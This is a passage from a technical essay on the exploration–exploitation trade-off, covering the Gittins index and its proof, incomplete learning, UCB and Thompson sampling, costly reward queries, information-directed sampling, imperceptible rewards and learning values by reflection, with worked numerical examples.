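All three agents expect 0.5 from the first play. The most patient one would give up a sure 0.86 to make that play, because if it finds a good arm, it has about a hundred rounds' worth of reward in which to use it. Its best plan also allows more failures, so the simple plans come close to the index at a discount factor of 0.75 but fall well below it at 0.99.

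Weber's table also shows that when γ is 0.9, the agent should leave the arm as soon as its index drops below the starting value of 0.7029. A failure on either of the first two plays is enough to cause this. If the first failure comes after two successes, the index is 0.7072, so the agent should stay. After a second failure, it should stay only if the arm has had at least five successes.

An arm can have a lower mean than another arm but a higher Gittins index. For example, an arm with one success and two failures has a mean of 0.4 and an index of 0.5163, while an arm with five successes and six failures has a mean of about 0.46 and an index of 0.5156. The agent should play the first arm because it knows less about that arm. For normally distributed rewards, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that raising the prior variance never lowers the index.

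### The theorem and a proof

The calculation so far involved one uncertain arm and a sure payment. Gittins and Jones proved that the agent can use the same index to choose optimally among many uncertain arms, by playing the arm with the highest index in every round. It can calculate each arm's index separately, even though the real alternative to an arm is the other uncertain arms and not a sure payment.

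Weber gives a proof that uses almost no algebra. Imagine a gambler who pays a casino a charge for each play. An arm's index is the highest charge at which he would be willing to start playing it, knowing he can stop whenever he likes. Suppose he starts at this charge. If the arm does badly, its index drops below the charge and he wants to stop, so the casino lowers the charge to the new index, which makes him just willing to carry on. If the arm does well, the charge stays the same. The charge for an arm is therefore the lowest index the arm has had so far, and it never rises.

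With several arms, the gambler pays the current charge of whichever arm he plays. He can't expect a profit overall, because he can at best expect to break even on each arm. So however he chooses arms, his expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted total of the charges he pays.

Always playing the arm with the highest current charge makes that total as large as possible. Each arm's charges never increase and depend only on that arm's own results, and discounting favours paying large charges early. If one arm's charges run 10, 10, 9, 5 and another's run 20, 15, 7, 4, this rule pays them in the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 4, which gives the largest discounted total.

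The index rule does this, and a gambler who follows it breaks even on average. He would lose money only if he abandoned an arm while its index was above its charge, because he would give up the expected gains that offset his earlier losses on that arm. Under the index rule he never leaves an arm in that position. His expected reward therefore equals the largest expected total of charges that any rule could produce, and no rule can earn more.

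The index also corrects a mistake that an agent makes when it looks only one step ahead. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, describe an agent that has already found a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for a fee of 1 each. One box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the other holds 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. The agent will keep only one prize. If it could open just one more box, it should open the one that may hold 14, for an expected gain of 1 compared with 0.6. But a box's index is the prize in hand at which opening the box stops being worth the fee, which is 12 for the box that may hold 14 and 13 for the box that may hold 18. Opening the box with the higher index first, and the other if the first is empty, yields 11.4 on average. The reverse order yields 11.3, because an agent that finds the 14 stops before opening the box that may hold 18.

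### Why the optimal agent can stop too soon

Suppose the alternative to the arm with the uniform prior gives a sure 0.6 per round, and γ is again 0.9. The sure option is worth 6 in total. If the agent tries the arm once, then stays with it for good after a success and switches to the sure option after a failure, the expected total is 6.2. Of this, 0.5 comes from the first round, 3 from staying after a success, and 2.7 from switching after a failure. Since 6.2 is more than 6, the agent explores.

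If the first play fails, the arm's index falls to 0.5001. This is less than 0.6, so the agent takes the sure payment. It will learn nothing more about the arm, so it never comes back. Yet the arm may have been better all along. The probability that the success rate is above 0.6 and the first play fails is

∫ (1 − θ) dθ from 0.6 to 1 = 0.08.

The arm is better than the sure payment with probability 0.4, and in one fifth of those cases the agent discards it after a single play. The agent can also discard a better arm later. After a success and a failure the index is 0.6346 and the agent stays, but a second failure lowers it to 0.5163 and the agent leaves. This sequence adds 0.015 to the probability of discarding a better arm.

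Michael Rothschild drew attention to this result in a 1974 paper about pricing. A shop that does not know how its customers will respond to two possible prices faces a two-armed bandit. Rothschild showed that a shop that experiments optimally will eventually settle on one price, and that with positive probability it will be the less profitable one. Economists call this incomplete learning. Two shops in identical circumstances can therefore end up permanently charging different prices, even though both experimented optimally.

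The agent makes no error when it leaves after one failure. It still gives the arm a 16% chance of being better, but it expects to lose more reward by finding out than it would gain. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which applies only when the agent can make the next observation without giving up reward.

A more patient agent makes this error less often. At a discount factor of 0.99, Villar and colleagues' table gives an index of 0.7005 after one failure and 0.5671 after two, so the agent tries a second time. The probability that it discards a better arm after two straight failures is about 0.02.

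Incomplete learning is a serious drawback in clinical trials. Villar and colleagues found in simulations that bandit rules put more patients on the better treatments than fixed randomisation does, but have much less statistical power to show that a treatment is better. They propose randomising a fixed share of patients to the control treatment and using the index to choose among the experimental ones. In 2015 they knew of no trial that had used the bandit solution. The Gittins rule suits a doctor who cares only about the discounted number of patients cured, which is the wrong objective for a regulator who wants to know which drug works.

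### What the theorem requires

The proof requires an arm's charges to stay the same while the agent plays another arm. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) lists the features of the model that make this possible. The agent plays one arm at a time and has no control over how that arm changes. The other arms are frozen. The reward depends only on the current state of the arm in play.

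Many realistic problems lack one of these features. A patient's condition may change while the doctor is trying something else, so an idle arm is not frozen. A factory may lose a day's output whenever it switches machines, so the reward depends on which machine it used the day before. An agent that can take a box without opening it has a choice to make within the arm, and Scully and Terenin include this among the problems where the index rule is no longer optimal. The arms must also be independent, but A and B in the running example are not, because a single reward hypothesis determines both payoffs.

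Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, points out that every proof of the theorem needs an infinite horizon and geometric discounting, in which each round counts for γ times as much as the one before. With a deadline, an unplayed arm still changes, because less time remains to use what we might learn from it.

Lattimore shows that following the index can be suboptimal, using an example with two rounds, no discounting and normally distributed rewards with variance 1. The agent's prior for the mean of the less familiar arm is centred on 0 with variance 1, and its prior for the better-known arm is centred on ν with variance 1/2. The two-round indices are about 0.195 for the less familiar arm and ν + 0.113 for the better-known arm, so the index rule starts with the better-known arm if ν is above about 0.082. Direct calculation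 shows that the agent should do so only if ν is above about 0.116. If ν is 0.1, following the index earns an average total of 0.318, while starting with the less familiar arm earns 0.335.

No other way of scoring the arms one by one can fix this. The counterexample again has two rounds without discounting. One machine is equally likely to be a type that always pays 1 or a type that never pays. A steadier machine has a 5/7 chance of being a type that pays 1 half the time and a 2/7 chance of being a type that always pays 1. With only these two options, starting with the all-or-nothing machine is worth 1.321 and starting with the steadier one is worth 1.286. If the agent can also take a sure payment of 0.67 per round, starting with the all-or-nothing machine is worth 1.335, starting with the steadier one is worth 1.346, and taking the sure payment twice is worth 1.34. Adding the sure payment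 reverses the order of the two machines, even though the agent still does not start with it. A rule that scores each arm on its own would have to rank the two machines the same way in both cases.

The index rule often performs nearly as well as the optimal policy even when the optimality theorem doesn't apply. In Lattimore's simulations with two arms and short horizons, the two were almost indistinguishable. Scully and Terenin call the theorem "rather fragile" but recommend comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent sure one even where the theorem fails. They report that such policies perform well in scheduling and in the search for good settings of an expensive experiment. These results support using the index as an approximation in problems that lack the required features, but they don't justify calling it optimal there.

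### Rules that keep exploring

Much of bandit theory aims for low regret rather than maximum discounted reward under a prior. Regret is the reward a rule loses compared with always playing the best arm, and the aim is to keep it low whatever the arms' true means are. Villar and colleagues note that a rule must keep sampling every arm forever if its average regret per round is to vanish in the long run. The optimal discounted agent in the example above does not do this. Because it leaves after one failure, it loses about 0.011 reward per round forever, averaged over the prior. This hardly matters to the agent at a discount factor of 0.9, because the hundredth round counts for less than 1/30,000 as much as the first.

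The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, prevents permanent neglect by adding a bonus to each arm's average reward so far. In the version that Lattimore describes, the agent plays the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(α log t / T),

where t is the number of the round, T is how often the agent has played that arm and α is a constant. If the agent neglects an arm, t grows while T does not, so the bonus rises until the agent tries the arm again. When α is above 2, the regret over n rounds grows only in proportion to log n, and no rule that does reasonably well for all possible means can improve on that rate.

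Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses a prior but does not plan ahead. In each round the agent draws a random value for each arm from its current beliefs and plays the arm with the highest draw. With a uniform prior and a sure alternative of 0.6, the agent tries the uncertain arm with probability 0.4. That probability falls to 0.16 after one failure and keeps shrinking with each further failure, but it never reaches zero, so a good arm that started badly will get another chance.

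The Gittins index is closely related to these rules. *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds* (2019) proves that as the agent becomes more patient, the index of an arm approaches a quantile of the prior distribution of its mean. The index of a very patient agent is therefore a kind of upper confidence bound. Lattimore proves that a version of the index for a known number of rounds, with a flat prior, also has regret that grows in proportion to log n. In his experiments, an approximation to this version did better than both UCB and Thompson sampling. Part of the advantage comes from knowing when the game ends, because the bonus implied by the index shrinks to zero as the last round approaches, while the UCB bonus keeps growing.

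An agent with good reason to trust its prior and discount factor should prefer the Gittins index wherever the theorem applies. The case for UCB is that its guarantee needs no prior. Lattimore warns that a prior that makes regret unusually small when one particular arm is best must make regret considerably larger when a different arm is best. More data may not correct a misplaced prior in a bandit problem, because the prior also determines which data the agent collects.

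### Agents that distrust their own prior

One response to this danger is to give the agent a set of priors and have it use gamma-maximin, the worst-case rule from Bradley and Steele's urn example. In *Gittins' Theorem under Uncertainty*, Samuel Cohen and Tanut Treetanthiploet study bandit problems with this kind of ambiguity aversion. They show that an index rule is still optimal, in a somewhat weaker sense than usual, if the arms satisfy a strong form of independence.

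Suppose the agent is unsure whether to start from the uniform prior or from the more pessimistic one it would have after seeing a failure. The pessimistic prior is the worst case at every step, so with γ = 0.9 the arm's index falls from 0.7029 under the uniform prior alone to 0.5001. The uniform prior's mean is 0.5, so the ambiguity removes almost all of the exploration bonus.

When the alternative is a sure 0.6, this agent never tries the arm. A single success would raise the arm's worst-case index to 0.6346, enough for the agent to keep playing, but the agent never makes the first pull. An agent with only the uniform prior tries a good arm at least once. Using worst-case reasoning to guard against a bad prior should therefore lead to incomplete learning more often.

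### When actions also change the agent's situation

In a bandit, the agent's choices change only its beliefs, and every arm remains available on the same terms. Most agents also change their physical situation when they act, for example by walking into another room or using up fuel. The general model, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, extends the earlier equation for V(b) by combining the physical state and the belief state into one state. A bandit is the special case with only one physical state.

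There is usually no index in the general case, because what an option is worth depends on where the agent is. Put the arm with the uniform prior in one room and the sure 0.6 in another, and let it take one round without reward to walk between them. With γ at 0.9, an agent standing in front of the uncertain arm should play it. The plan of trying it once and leaving after a failure is worth 5.93, while walking straight to the sure payment is worth 5.4. An agent with the same beliefs that starts in the other room should stay where it is, for a value of 6. Even if one play told it everything about the arm, going there would be worth only about 5.68. (Some moves can't be reversed at any price, which makes exploring a different kind of gamble.)

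Engineers often replace the full equation with exploration bonuses for unfamiliar states or surprising observations. *BAMDP Shaping* (Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, 2025) uses the Bayes-adaptive model to explain when such bonuses help. It splits the value of a combined state into the value of the information the agent has gathered and the value of its physical state under its prior beliefs. A bonus guides the agent well if it tracks these quantities and misleads the agent otherwise. In the standard example of a bad bonus, a bonus for surprise can keep an agent in front of a television showing static, because the next picture is always unpredictable but never useful.

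Their remedy is to define a function Φ of the combined state and add a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward at each step. Over a whole sequence of actions, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and, if Φ is bounded, leave only −Φ(starting state), which is the same for every policy. The bonus can therefore speed up training by giving earlier feedback about useful information, but it can't make a worse way of exploring score higher than a better one. Lidayan and colleagues tested such a bonus on bandits whose arms give a reward of 1 or 0, where it helped an agent trained across many such problems learn how to explore them.

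## What changes when the unknown is the reward function itself?

The Gittins index works because the arms of a bandit are independent and the agent sees the reward from every play. An agent that is uncertain about its reward function often has neither advantage. Each hypothesis about the reward function specifies the reward of every option, so evidence about one option is also evidence about the others. The agent may also never see its reward. For example, the reward of a robot that cooks dinner depends on how much its owner likes the meal, which the owner may not tell it.

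### One hypothesis fixes every payoff

In the running example, a single play of A reveals what B is worth, but the index rule doesn't account for this. When γ is 0.25, it gives both A and B an index of 5.71, less than the 6 from C, so an agent following the rule would take C forever and collect a discounted total of 8. An agent that tries A first expects 5 in the first round and gets 10 in every later round under either hypothesis, for a total of 8.33. Exploring is better whenever γ is above 1/5, but the index rule explores only when γ is above 1/3. The index is too low because it leaves out the value of learning, when A fails, that B yields 10.

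Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study a gambler with two biased coins. One coin wins with some known probability above 1/2, the other loses with that same probability, and the gambler doesn't know which is which. A win on one coin is as informative as a loss on the other, so the gambler learns the same amount from either and loses nothing by always playing the coin that looks better. If the gambler knows that one of the coins is fair, playing that coin reveals nothing, and earning and learning conflict again. Under a rule explained below, total regret stays bounded with the two linked coins but grows logarithmically with the number of rounds when one coin is fair. In the running example, A and B resemble the linked coins and C resembles the fair one.

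Dependence can also make planning easier. When the payoffs of the options are the only unknown, an agent with reward hypotheses has to track only one probability per hypothesis, however many options it has. With two or three hypotheses, it can solve the equation for V(b) directly, without an index.

### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first presented at a workshop in 2016, study what happens when the agent has to pay to see its reward. In each round the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward. It earns the reward either way, but observing it costs a fixed amount c, the query cost. In the bandit version, the agent wants to minimise

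E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ],

where μ* is the mean of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent queries in that round and 0 if it doesn't. The model assumes that the answer arrives at once and concerns only the action just taken. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person on call to answer immediately can itself be expensive.

If the rewards in the running example are hidden, taking A without a query is pointless, because its average reward is 5 and the agent learns nothing. Only a query on A or B is useful, since C's reward is 6 under both hypotheses. Over n rounds without discounting, querying A in the first round and then taking the right option is worth 5 − c + 10(n − 1), while always taking C is worth 6n. The query is therefore worthwhile if c is less than 4n − 5, which is 3 for two rounds and 35 for ten.

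This agent loses 4 for each round it delays, since it collects 6 from C when it could already be collecting 10. Krueger and colleagues make the general argument for bandits with a known number of rounds. An agent that doesn't query starts the next round with the same beliefs and less time to use an answer, so querying can't become worthwhile later if it isn't worthwhile now. The optimal agent therefore does all its querying at the start, then stops for good at a point that depends on the answers it gets.

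### Why queries make learning slower

Theorists have studied simple games in which the agent sees only part of what happens. They classify these games by how fast regret must grow over n rounds in the worst case. A game is trivial if regret is zero, easy if it grows in proportion to n^(1/2), hard if it grows in proportion to n^(2/3), and hopeless if it grows in proportion to n. Ordinary bandits are easy, and bandits with a query cost are hard.

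A rough calculation explains the exponents. Suppose the means of two arms differ by Δ, so the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, each observation adds at most Δ to regret, because at worst the agent plays the inferior arm. Learning which arm is better then adds about 1/Δ in total, while never learning it adds up to nΔ over n rounds. The two are equal when Δ is n^(−1/2), and regret is then about n^(1/2). With a query cost of c, the same observations add c/Δ². That equals nΔ when Δ is (c/n)^(1/3), and regret is then about c^(1/3)n^(2/3). For a million rounds and a query cost of 1, regret is around 10,000, compared with around 1,000 in the ordinary bandit. In both cases the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as n grows.

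Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling keep an agent exploring in ordinary bandits, but they can't be used to decide when to query. Both choose an action only if it might be the best one, and taking an arm and querying its reward is always worse, by c, than taking the same arm without querying. An agent that follows either rule therefore never queries and learns nothing about its rewards.

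### Why no index can rank the queries

An index rule can't solve the problem either, because whether to query one arm or another can depend on the value of a third. Krueger and colleagues take this point from Nicholas Hay and colleagues. Suppose one query reveals an arm's payoff for good, and the game is so long that we can ignore the rewards earned while querying. Each query costs the equivalent of 0.2 per round over the whole game. Arm X pays 6 or 10 with equal probability. Arm Y pays 9 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing.

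With only these two arms, the agent should query Y first. If Y pays 9, it should query X as well, and if Y pays nothing, it should take X unseen. This plan is worth 8.125 per round, compared with at most 8.075 for querying X first and 8 for taking X without any query. If we add a third arm that always pays 9, Y can no longer beat the best alternative, so querying it is worthless, while querying X gains 0.5 at a cost of 0.2. The third arm reverses the order of the two queries, just as a sure payment reversed the order of two machines in the two-round bandit. The example depends on the agent being free to take X without querying it.

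### Valuing more than one query at a time

An agent can stop querying too early if it uses the shortcut of asking only when the next answer is worth the reward it gives up to ask, because information can have increasing returns. For example, suppose that a familiar arm yields 0.6 per round, and that the agent started with a uniform prior on an unfamiliar arm and has seen four successes and four failures. The unfamiliar arm's expected success rate is 0.5, and another success would raise it only to about 0.55. No single answer could change the agent's choice, so the one-step value of a query is zero. Yet the unfamiliar arm is better with probability 0.27, and knowing its success rate would be worth about 235 in expected reward over 10,000 rounds. Even if each query reduces total reward by only 1, an agent that values queries one at a time will never make one.

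The exact solution values whole sequences of queries, but the number of belief states grows as n^(2K) for K arms. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of 10⁴⁸. Krueger and colleagues propose an approximation, which they call the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates m, the number of successive queries it would take to bring the second-best arm level with the best one. It queries if

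c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the best-looking arm now),

where α is a constant that the designer sets. In the example above, their formula puts m at 2, although it would really take three successes in a row to change the agent's mind. With α at 1, the agent compares a cost of 2 with an expected regret of 235, so it queries. Once the inequality fails, it commits to the best-looking arm for the rest of the game.

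In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more robust to changes in the query cost. Two of the competing methods ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly as a result. On one problem with six arms, the heuristic had slightly less regret than a rule with a fixed stopping time, and its performance depended less on tuning. These modest results support planning several queries ahead.

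### What to ask when actions lead somewhere

When the agent's actions also change its situation, it has to decide which rewards are worth asking about. Every chess game starts from the same position, so if a player received a reward for that position, knowing its size could not change any move. Querying it would give positive information gain but have zero value of information. Krueger and colleagues built a test in which a long corridor forks at the end, so only the two final squares are worth querying. Algorithms that estimated the value of knowing each reward did better on this test than algorithms that queried every square equally often.

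The estimates worked less well in a chain of ten squares with a reward only at the end. With them, the agent collected more reward but also made more queries, which left it worse off overall. When the query cost was 10, never querying did remarkably well. Krueger and colleagues used small environments and crude estimates from a single sampled environment, and they warn against treating the comparison as a rigorous evaluation.

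An agent that can move between states may also have a good reason to delay its queries. It can learn where its actions lead without querying, then ask only about the states it can reach. The rule that all querying comes first is therefore specific to bandits, where waiting doesn't help the agent ask better questions.

Assuming that the agent can always make a query for a fixed penalty is also a simplification. A supervisor may be in the room only some of the time, and a sensor may cover only part of a building. More recent work models these limits as a *monitored* Markov decision process, in which the environment produces a reward after every action and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent may first have to act on the monitor, for example by walking to where the sensor works.

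Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, argue that optimism can fail when the agent can't see an action's reward. The agent's exploration bonus for that action doesn't shrink, so it may keep repeating the action even though it learns nothing from it. It may also ignore an action that lowers its reward but would switch the monitor on. They offer a different exploration strategy and prove that it converges to an optimal policy.

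A later algorithm for the same kind of problem keeps two sets of estimates, one to make sure the agent observes every observable reward and another to find the best policy. If some rewards are never observable, the algorithm converges to the policy with the best worst case, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would choose the policy with the highest expected reward. Suppose C gives a reward of 4 in the running example and no action ever reveals the reward for A or B. The worst case for A or B is 0, so the cautious policy takes C. An agent that maximises the mixture reward takes A or B, for an expected reward of 5.

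### Weighing lost reward against information

The agents above can observe their reward at a price. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, describe one that never observes it and has to combine what it learns about the world with what it learns about a person's preferences. Each arm produces an outcome of 1 with unknown probability φ, and otherwise 0. The person has an unknown degree of preference θ for the outcome 1 from that arm. The expected reward is

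φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ),

which is high when the likely outcome is the one the person prefers. Instead of playing an arm, the agent can ask the person about one of the arms. It then receives a yes with probability θ and a reward of −1.

Under uniform priors, every arm starts with an expected reward of 1/2. One successful play of an arm raises the expected value of φ to 2/3 but leaves the expected reward at 1/2, because the agent doesn't know whether the person likes that outcome. One favourable answer without a play also leaves the expected reward at 1/2, but the two together raise it to 5/9. An agent that values each observation on its own would therefore see no reason to make either one.

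Jeon and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling never asks the person anything. Asking is never the best action, because it gives a reward of −1, while every arm gives at least 0. The agent plays the arms at random forever, no matter how many outcomes it sees, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

They also prove that an explore-then-exploit agent has regret that grows in proportion to the total number of rounds. This agent gathers as much information as possible for a set number of rounds, then takes whatever looks best. However long the first phase lasts, the agent has some chance of picking the wrong arm and keeping it forever. Jeon and Van Roy see the same pattern in how companies train language models, since they collect human preferences first and then deploy the model without further exploration.

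This is compatible with the result that an agent with a query cost should query first and then stop, though the two seem to conflict. That agent knows how many rounds there are and decides when to stop based on the answers. The explore-then-exploit agent stops at a time fixed in advance, whatever it has found and however long the game lasts. If its exploration phase grew with the length of the game, regret need not be linear. The theorem is therefore an argument against setting the amount of exploration without considering how long the agent will act on the results, and it doesn't show that an agent should never stop asking.

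Jeon and Van Roy's solution is information-directed sampling, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014. In every round, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimise

(expected regret in this round)² / (expected information gain).

The agent will accept a loss if it learns enough in return. An action that teaches the agent nothing has an infinite regret-to-information ratio unless its regret is zero, so the agent can't settle on such an action while it still expects to be losing reward. The agent never needs to randomize between more than two actions to make the best choice.

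In the running example with visible rewards, the best option always pays 10, so the expected regret is 5 for A and 4 for C. A yields one bit of information and C yields none, so the ratio of squared expected regret to information is 25 for A and infinite for C. No mixture of the two has a lower ratio than A alone, so the agent explores by taking A. If rewards are hidden and each query reduces the reward by 7, querying A has an expected regret of 12 and a ratio of 144. Querying A half the time and otherwise taking C has an average regret of 8 and yields half a bit on average, for a ratio of 128. No other mixture has a lower ratio, so the agent chooses between querying A and taking C with equal probability.

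Information-directed sampling would toss the same coin whether 2 rounds remained or 1,000. With two rounds left, querying first lowers the expected total from 12 to 8. With 1,000 left, the agent should query at once, but the coin delays the query by one round on average, which lowers the expected total by 4. Information-directed sampling is therefore not Bayes-optimal, though it works well as a rule of thumb in long games. Hirling and colleagues reduce this problem for discounted rewards by making the measure of information depend on the discount factor. They also add a parameter that sets how much the agent explores, from greedy to strongly exploratory.

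Another weakness is that the ratio uses information gain where a Bayes-optimal agent would use the value of information. In Jeon and Van Roy's version, the information gain includes what the agent learns about every unknown quantity, even those irrelevant to which arm is best.

For the problem with hidden preferences, Jeon and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling has regret of at most

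√(33 ln 4T) · |A|^(3/4) · T^(3/4),

where T is the number of rounds and |A| is the number of actions, including questions. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero. But the constants are large. With sixteen arms and sixteen questions, the bound is higher than the regret of an agent that earns nothing at all until the game has lasted more than twenty billion rounds.

Jeon and Van Roy's experiment is more informative about games of realistic length. They compared information-directed sampling with two explore-then-exploit agents on ten random problems with sixteen arms each. These agents tried every action 100 or 500 times before committing, but in a significant number of cases they still chose the wrong arm, so their regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret of information-directed sampling after t rounds was roughly 16√t, which grows much more slowly than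 the bound allows, and Jeon and Van Roy conjecture that the true rate is of this order.

The conjecture is compatible with the n^(2/3) rate for query costs because that rate describes the worst case, while Jeon and Van Roy average over a prior. After m observations, the agent is likely to confuse two arms only if their means differ by less than about 1/√m. Under a smooth prior, a gap that small has probability about 1/√m, and confusing the arms then loses about 1/√m per round. The expected loss over T rounds is therefore about T/m, plus m for the observations. Setting m to √T makes the total of order √T. An agent that trusts its prior can therefore expect to lose much less by querying than the worst case suggests.

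### Rewards that only an experiment can reveal

Sometimes the agent can't look up its reward or ask about it, and has to learn it by experiment. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box, moving the tools by pulling levers on the outside. The machine can open a shutter to look in, but this makes the tools jerk about and ruins the work. It therefore has to spend most of its time making paperclips it can't see, and look in only occasionally to check its methods. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the experiment is a single query with a fixed penalty.

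An agent can always replace a hidden reward with its expected value given what it has observed, just as it replaces a set of reward hypotheses with the mixture reward. Kosoy shows that this can change a policy's regret but not its expected reward. The mixture reward is therefore enough for choosing a policy, but it doesn't show how much reward the agent loses by not knowing the true reward. For example, if the payoffs of A and B are hidden and C isn't available, every policy earns 5 per round with no regret by the mixture reward. But by the true reward, an agent that knew the payoffs would earn 10, so the regret is 5 in every round.

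Some uncertainty about reward can never be resolved by exploring. In Kosoy's simplest example, one button puts the world into a state worth 1 and another puts it into a state worth 0, and the agent doesn't know which button does which. The two states look the same and respond in the same way to everything the agent can do. The agent knows how much each state is worth and can reverse any mistake, but it will still average 1/2 per round forever, while an informed agent would earn 1 per round after the first press.

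By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the relative probability of two reward hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If every possible observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, whatever the agent does, no experiment can move their relative probability from its prior value. Asking a person helps only because the agent assumes that the answer depends on which hypothesis is true.

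Kosoy rules out undetectable differences by defining a state of the world as the probabilities of everything the agent might go on to observe under every course of action. Two states that no course of action could distinguish therefore count as one and must have the same reward. She also requires the reward to vary continuously, and the reward of a lottery between states to be the average of their rewards. She proves that for every such reward function there is an experiment that is certain to end and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. The estimate is right on average, though a single run may be far off.

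The proofs in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describe an algorithm in which the agent follows one policy for a while, pauses to run an experiment on the reward, and then chooses a new policy. If we treat 1/(1 − γ) as the length of the game and ignore logarithms, total regret grows no faster than the length to the power 2/3, compared with 1/2 when rewards are visible. Bandits have the same exponents, 2/3 with a query cost and 1/2 without one. The proof assumes that the agent can never do permanent damage.

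Restricting an agent to detectable rewards prevents it from valuing differences it can't observe. Kosoy's example is a bodyguard robot that could save someone by stepping in front of a bullet. The robot will observe nothing after it is destroyed, so it can't distinguish the world in which the person then lives from the one in which the person dies. Under her definition, both worlds must have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer the sacrifice. A designer who wants the robot to care about what happens after its destruction must let it value something it could never check, and no learning guarantee covers that part of its reward.

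### Thinking over one's own values

An agent can also learn about its values by thinking about them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025, revised 2026) proves that doing so has positive expected value under certain assumptions. It starts from the idea that an option is usually a bundle of more specific options that the agent hasn't yet told apart.

Suppose the agent in the running example notices that there are two ways to take C, one worth 8 and the other worth 4. Without thinking about it, the agent would have been equally likely to do either, which is why C was worth 6. Now it can choose the better way and get 8.

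In general, let an option with present value U₀ divide into two versions worth u₁ and u₂, and let q be the probability that an agent that simply chose the option would carry out the first version. The agent doesn't yet know these numbers but has expectations about them. London and Mohseni assume that

U₀ = E[ q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂ ],

so the agent doesn't expect reflection to raise or lower its opinion of the option on average. They also assume that u₁ and u₂ may turn out to differ, that thinking is free, and that the option is one of the best at present.

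The proof relies on the fact that the better of the two versions is worth at least as much as any weighted average of them, and strictly more if their values differ and the agent might have carried out either one. In expectation, the agent therefore does better than U₀ if it thinks first. If it would have carried out the better version anyway, thinking gains it nothing.

Good's theorem also compares a maximum with an average, so the new result could be the old one in different words. We can test this by splitting the gain in two:

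E[max(u₁, u₂)] − U₀ = ( max(E[u₁], E[u₂]) − U₀ ) + ( E[max(u₁, u₂)] − max(E[u₁], E[u₂]) ).

The last bracket is the value of information in Good's sense, because it compares choosing a version after learning the values with choosing one beforehand. The bracket before it is what the agent gains, without learning anything, by choosing which version to carry out instead of leaving the choice to chance. If one version is worth 8 and the other 4, an informed choice gains 2 over chance. That whole gain comes from control if the agent already knows which version is better, and from information if it thinks either is equally likely to be.

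For a single agent, the theorem combines Good's result with the familiar point that extra options can't hurt an agent that chooses well. It extends these ideas to distinctions the agent hasn't yet drawn, which requires a stronger assumption. In Good's setting, the rule that expected future beliefs equal present ones follows from the probability calculus, because the agent can list the possible results. An agent can't list distinctions it has never thought of, so London and Mohseni have to assume that rationality requires the corresponding rule for values.

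Even this rule may not be enough if the agent has a true reward function to discover. Suppose that both ways of taking C are really worth 6, and that thinking makes one of them, at random, look worth 8 and the other 4. The average is still 6, so the rule holds. According to the theorem, the agent gains 2 by thinking, but it still gets 6. The theorem's gain is measured by the values the agent has after reflection, which is reasonable if reflection settles those values. If reflection is supposed to track something independent, the agent also needs grounds to trust each revised value, as Skyrms requires for changes of belief.

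When thinking takes effort, London and Mohseni's agent continues as long as the next refinement is worth the effort. They prove that this is optimal if each refinement is worth less than the one before. But learning about values doesn't always have diminishing returns. In Jeon and Van Roy's problem, a fact about an arm and a fact about the person are each worth nothing until the agent has both. An agent that stops as soon as the next thought isn't worth the effort can then make the same mistake as one that values queries one at a time.

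Refinement can sometimes remove the need for a common scale. Suppose that telling the truth scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, while staying silent scores 5 and 6. An agent that can't weigh honesty against kindness has no way to choose. It may then realize that it could tell the truth gently, scoring 9 and 7, or bluntly, scoring 7 and −1. The two versions average 8 and 3, as the reflection rule requires, and the gentle one is better than silence on both counts. London and Mohseni prove that refinement has a positive probability of resolving a dilemma this way if the agent's expectations allow for such an option, though there may not be one.

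London and Mohseni's results for games go furthest beyond Good's theorem, which can fail when a rival sees what the agent has learned. They prove that in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, if one player refines an option, both can expect to gain at the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For example, a baker and an arborist fighting over a rare orange can both gain once they notice that one wants the rind and the other the seeds. But the proof assumes that the newly noticed differences affect the two players' payoffs independently, so the refined game is no longer one of pure conflict. They accept that this isn't true of chess or poker. The players may also settle on a different equilibrium, where the theorem doesn't guarantee that both gain.

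## Should an agent uncertain about its reward always explore?

An agent that doesn't know its true reward function seems to have every reason to find out. The bandit results already cast doubt on this, because an optimal agent sometimes gives up on an arm that is in fact the best (incomplete learning), and a high query cost can make asking pointless. We can see when exploring is justified by writing out the argument for always doing it, which needs six premises:

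1. The agent is uncertain about its reward function.
2. Some observation it could make would shift its beliefs.
3. The shift could change what it chooses.
4. The gain from choosing differently exceeds the cost of the observation.
5. Exploring leaves the agent able to use what it learns.
6. The agent's prior gives enough weight to the outcomes in which exploring pays.

The agent in question is uncertain by definition. But the other premises can all fail, however uncertain it is, so the answer is no.

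### When there is no evidence to find

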